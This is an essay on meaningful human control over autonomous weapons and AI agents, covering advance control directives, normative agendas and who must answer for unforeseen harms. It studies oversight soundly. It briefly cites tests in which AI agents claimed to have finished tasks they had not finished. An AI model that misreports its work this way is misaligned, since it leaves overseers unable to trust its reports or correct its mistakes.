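- They can choose hardware that rules some outcomes out. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that shuts itself down after an hour should be harmless after that.
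- They can choose the place and time. For example, they can avoid farmland altogether or launch at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are.
- They can set the targeting parameters. They might require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack. On soft ground, where a moving tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the seismic sensor so that the weapon can still find a match.

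Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do it. According to Wood, every armoured vehicle the weapon attacks is a target because the soldier willed it. Wood also holds that if the soldier knows the weapon might hit bulldozers, takes precautions, and it hits one anyway, he was still in control. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians may be inside.

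This holds only if the soldier knows the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that the people and states involved are trying to obey the law.

### The thermostat and the shot in the air

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He says he controls his office thermostat even though it tracks none of his moral reasons. If a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, he has a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. In a more advanced version, the thermostat learns how warm its owner feels. When he puts on a thick sweater, it cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood says that the thermostat was under meaningful human control throughout and that its owner simply forgot an obligation.

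On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, though, the owner and the thermostat together have to respond to reasons, and the owner could have turned up the heating. If being able to respond is enough, they pass the test. If the temperature actually has to vary with the reasons, they fail, but that may be the right result, since the room was cold when there was good reason for it to be warm.

Wood adds that it would make no difference if the owner could change the setting only early in the morning. That is plausible if he knew about the visit by then. But if the colleague phones at noon to say he is coming, the owner may remember his obligation and still be unable to adjust the thermostat.

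In another of Wood's examples, someone fires blindly into the air. She doesn't control where the bullets land, but Wood says that she has meaningful control over the gun and uses it negligently. He argues that otherwise a soldier would lose control of his weapon whenever the wind blew.

He is right that she can't escape blame by saying that she had no control over the bullets. But the tracing condition already gives this result, as it did for the manager of the hospital shuttle that braked only for vests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory implies that the shuttle was not under control, whereas Wood would presumably say that the manager controlled it negligently. They can agree that the manager is to blame, but they disagree about whether patients on the crossing should be able to infer from the word "controlled" that the machine responds to the reasons for stopping.

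Wood's account also seems to require more than his example suggests. He says a machine extends a person's will only if she can reasonably foresee what it will cause, and someone who fires blindly can't. He separates control over a tool from control over outcomes, but limits on place, time and target are useful because they narrow the possible outcomes.

### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood distinguishes between a machine that extends a person's will, by helping her do what she has decided to do, and one onto which she offloads her will, by letting it decide for her. His main example of offloading is decision-support software that sifts through intelligence and recommends targets. If an analyst trusts the software more than herself, she approves strikes without judging them. Because she sees its recommendation first, it also shapes what she then thinks about the target. Wood concludes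 that she lacks meaningful control even though she is in the loop and may approve every strike, whereas a soldier who can no longer recall his weapon may have it.

The analyst has a proximal intention to strike a particular building but few reasons of her own for choosing it. The soldier has no proximal intention about any one vehicle, only a distal intention. If he really has thought it through, he plausibly has more control than the analyst.

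But a commander could also accept whatever grid square and sensor settings a planning program suggests, launch an off-the-loop weapon, and offload her will as completely as the analyst does. Wood says that people who deploy such weapons must consider the whole engagement in advance. They should, but some won't. He grants that decision-support software doesn't always lead to offloading, and he describes his account of the distinction as a first look. Whether people offload their will seems to depend more on how they use a machine than on what kind of machine it is.

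### Human judgement over each attack

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over each individual attack. Wood objects that this would forbid many existing missile defences, which often work without a person in or on the loop. It is also unclear what counts as one attack when a single munition releases several warheads, and in international law an attack can be an operation made up of many strikes.

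A more flexible version comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, who adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
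5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for systems that only shoot down incoming shells and missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on where and when the weapon operates are so tight that the choice of targets reliably traces back to a person.

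One worry is that circumstances will change after launch. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radar to destroy. During that time, the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school, but the officer who launched the weapon based her decision on the area as it was at launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to remain available as a "fail-safe actor" who catches mistakes that engineered safeguards miss. They point out that machines make mistakes people wouldn't. In tests designed to fool them, for instance, image-recognition systems have mistaken turtles for rifles.

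Amoroso and Tamburrini also use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she didn't. Suppose the outcome is the weapon destroying the tanks in D-14 and nothing else. On most nights, the order to launch would bring this about. But it would not on a night when a farmer takes out his combine harvester at two in the morning because rain is forecast. To claim control, the commander must be confident that tonight is not such a night, and her confidence should fall with every hour the weapon spends searching.

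The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. If an officer fires a salvo at one specific line of tanks, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the choice of targets to her, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. But a Brimstone can also search for targets within a "kill box" that an operator marks out. In that case, they think a link is missing, because the missile makes the final choice. The Royal Air Force's earlier version worked only this way. It didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had it modified to let a person pick out the target with a laser.

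Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, Wood thinks that responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time, and that precautions should increase with the distance between launch and impact. They disagree mainly about who decides whether the limits are narrow enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree beforehand on which uses are acceptable and forbid the rest, whereas Wood relies on competent deployers acting in good faith. A commander who badly wants to attack has a motive to judge her own precautions adequate, so the stricter default seems better for a weapon that searches for hours, though it matters less for one that reaches a known military target within a minute.

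### Advance control directives

If control depends this heavily on distal intentions, people could write them down carefully. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before they release a system that will act out of contact with them. It is meant for machines that act too fast for people to follow, machines that do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, and large numbers of machines working at once.

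Each country would settle the details, but a directive would typically contain:

- a description of the machine, including its range, sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out and their limits
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
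- what should happen to a damaged machine
- what the machine must record for later review.

The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experts in simulation and operations. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds or speeding up a long undersea patrol, so that people can judge each decision at human speed. A commander who knows the machine intimately then signs it. More senior commanders need to understand the directive's main decisions and limits, and Devitt suggests they should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

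The signature is supposed to establish who is responsible, because it shows that a particular person understood and authorised what the machine might do. The manufacturer is responsible for the functions it designed, and the commander for the behaviour she authorised. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare the machine's records with the directive. Devitt stresses that the signature counts only if the commander was free to refuse and had all the relevant facts. If her staff gave her selected information to secure her agreement, she hasn't made the decision in the sense that responsibility requires.

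The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. These documents appeared in the 1970s, mostly to let people refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover the decisions that later arise. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have planned for, and that it can't change its mind or depart from what they have authorised.

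But the military version compares badly with the medical one. Relatives and doctors apply a care directive at the bedside, and they can ask what the patient would have wanted in a situation she didn't describe. An advance control directive may have no one to interpret it this way when an unforeseen situation arises. Patients also decide about their own treatment, while the people in D-14 have not agreed to anything.

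Devitt acknowledges that plans fail in war, and cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to a British disaster. Devitt proposes that the machine compare what it senses with the scenarios in its directive and adjust within limits, for example when it has unexpectedly lost fuel. Once back in contact, it reports what happened, which can help commanders improve the next directive. But it can adjust only if it detects that something has changed. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence, but fog may be making every vehicle look like a truck, or the enemy may have put up cardboard cut-outs. Devitt notes that getting a machine to recognise when its readings are unreliable may be intractable.

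Some surprises force a choice between values. An unmanned vessel on a secret patrol may come across a stranded boat with people on board. It could help them only by revealing its position. Devitt says that directives must cover what a machine will leave undone as well as what it will do, and that commanders are responsible for both. But if nobody thought of the stranded boat, the directive doesn't settle who is morally responsible for leaving it behind. Devitt accepts the usual view that people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Signing the directive therefore makes the commander responsible for what they considered or should have considered, but not for something unforeseeable.

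### The secretary and the students

Baum and colleagues try to deal with surprises by treating the advance intention as something people keep revising. Suppose their research-group leader has told her AI secretary to decline low-priority meeting requests but hasn't yet given it any instructions about her students. Each refusal is defensible, because the slot was taken or the topic seemed minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to collaborators and journalists who booked earlier.

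Suppose the secretary receives 60 requests in a week, 10 of them from students, and declines 14. If 8 of the 14 are from students, it has declined 80 per cent of the students' requests and 12 per cent of the others. The group leader would be appalled, since supervising students is one of her main commitments. Yet if she had reviewed the refusals one at a time, she might well have approved all 14. Human judgement of each act therefore doesn't guarantee that the acts together serve her distal aims.

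Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content:

- Purposes state what the agent should pursue, and what takes priority when purposes conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries state what it may do, such as declining meetings but never forwarding unpublished work.
- Considerations are the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students.
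- Escalation triggers state when it must hand a decision back to her. She could ask to hear about any group of people who have had more than half of their requests declined that week.

A manager can leave much of this unsaid with a human secretary, who picks up what matters from colleagues and can explain in conversation why it matters. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on either of these with an AI agent, so they have to make their distal reasons explicit.

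Baum and colleagues don't expect the user to write a complete agenda. She specifies one, lets the agent run, inspects the results, and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments she didn't know she had left out, cases where the agenda gave no answer, and objections from people the agent has affected. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more refined. It never ends, because a new fact can always make an exception to a sensible default necessary. For example, she may let the agent turn down journalists who write unprompted, then learn that one of them is an old collaborator.

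### Answerable without being at fault

Suppose the agenda was good and she inspected the results carefully, but the agent exposed a confidential draft. If nothing in its earlier behaviour had suggested this, she could not have foreseen it, so on many accounts nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues hold that she is still answerable, meaning that the collaborator whose draft it was can demand an explanation and she owes him one. He may blame her if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened, but not otherwise.

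David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no chance to prevent this particular leak at the time, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Because protecting drafts was part of her role, she has to answer for how she used that chance.

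This seems a fair account of what she owes the collaborator. It also helps with the earlier worry that the victim of a blameless accident may find nobody who can explain it. But some people want more from responsibility than this. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for instance, deny that compensation from the state can replace punishing individuals for war crimes. A commander whose autonomous weapon has killed civilians may meet her duty to answer by giving a full and honest account of her precautions, even though no one has been punished.

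Baum and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of failure. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something her role requires. | She never mentions her students. | The group leader |
| Translation | The system can't take up the agenda in a usable form. | It turns her duty to students into a rule to keep Tuesdays free. | The provider |
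| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while it runs. | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda. | She never looks at the week's refusals. | The group leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say the provider's duty to answer doesn't reduce the group leader's, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

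Inspection is the weak point in practice. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. A group leader who relies on such reports learns little from them. She may also treat the agenda and the weekly review as paperwork, in which case she only appears to be in control. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses of these agents if current technology can't support proper inspection and revision, even though the agents are attractive largely because they save people from checking.

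### When something unforeseen happens

Bratman defends habitually sticking to a plan only for cases where people don't stop to deliberate. He sets this limit to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

A released system can have something like habits without the deliberation that would correct them. People decide beforehand what will make it stop or ask for help, and it carries on in all other cases. If families unexpectedly flee through D-14 at night on tractors, the system may have no instruction to stop for them. Baum and colleagues write about software agents, but a weapon with a radio link could also follow an agenda.

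| Arrangement | What the weapon does | Who can reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set before launch | It attacks whatever matches its parameters. | Nobody after launch |
| Advance control directive | It holds fire if the directive covers something like this convoy. Otherwise it attacks. | The commander, once contact resumes |
| Normative agenda | It asks a person if a trigger applies. Otherwise it attacks. | A person, if the weapon asks, or at the next inspection |

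The agenda seems best because it can bring a person back while there is still time, but its trigger for unfamiliar situations helps only if the machine can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. This weapon's sensors can't distinguish a column of tractors from a column of tanks, just as the students' requests couldn't be distinguished from other minor requests, so all three arrangements produce the same attack.

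Inspection would reveal the mistake afterwards, which is valuable when the harm is small and repairable, as when the group leader can see her students the following week. But she can't take back a manuscript once someone has read it, and nobody can bring back the families in D-14. For harms like these, Wood's tight limits matter more than a good procedure for learning from mistakes.

It may also help to let a machine give up its plan easily. Makowski (2016) argues in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that Bratman's demand for stability needs to be supplemented with what he calls plasticity, which he applies mainly to plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. A weapon that shuts itself down after an hour, or whenever two of its sensors disagree, does something similar. If holding fire does little harm, designers can make the weapon stop at the slightest doubt.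 This doesn't work for a missile defence, because the incoming missile gets through if the system stops.

Suppose the commander hears about the families ten minutes after launch. She sees that the attack would be a terrible mistake, and in Bratman's terms she has strong reason to drop the plan. She can form a new intention, but the weapon will not respond to it. If she could have chosen a weapon with a recall signal and took this one because it was cheaper, she is to blame for that choice, however carefully she set the limits. If the enemy would have jammed any signal, she had to judge before launch whether she knew enough about the coming hour to release a weapon she could not recall.
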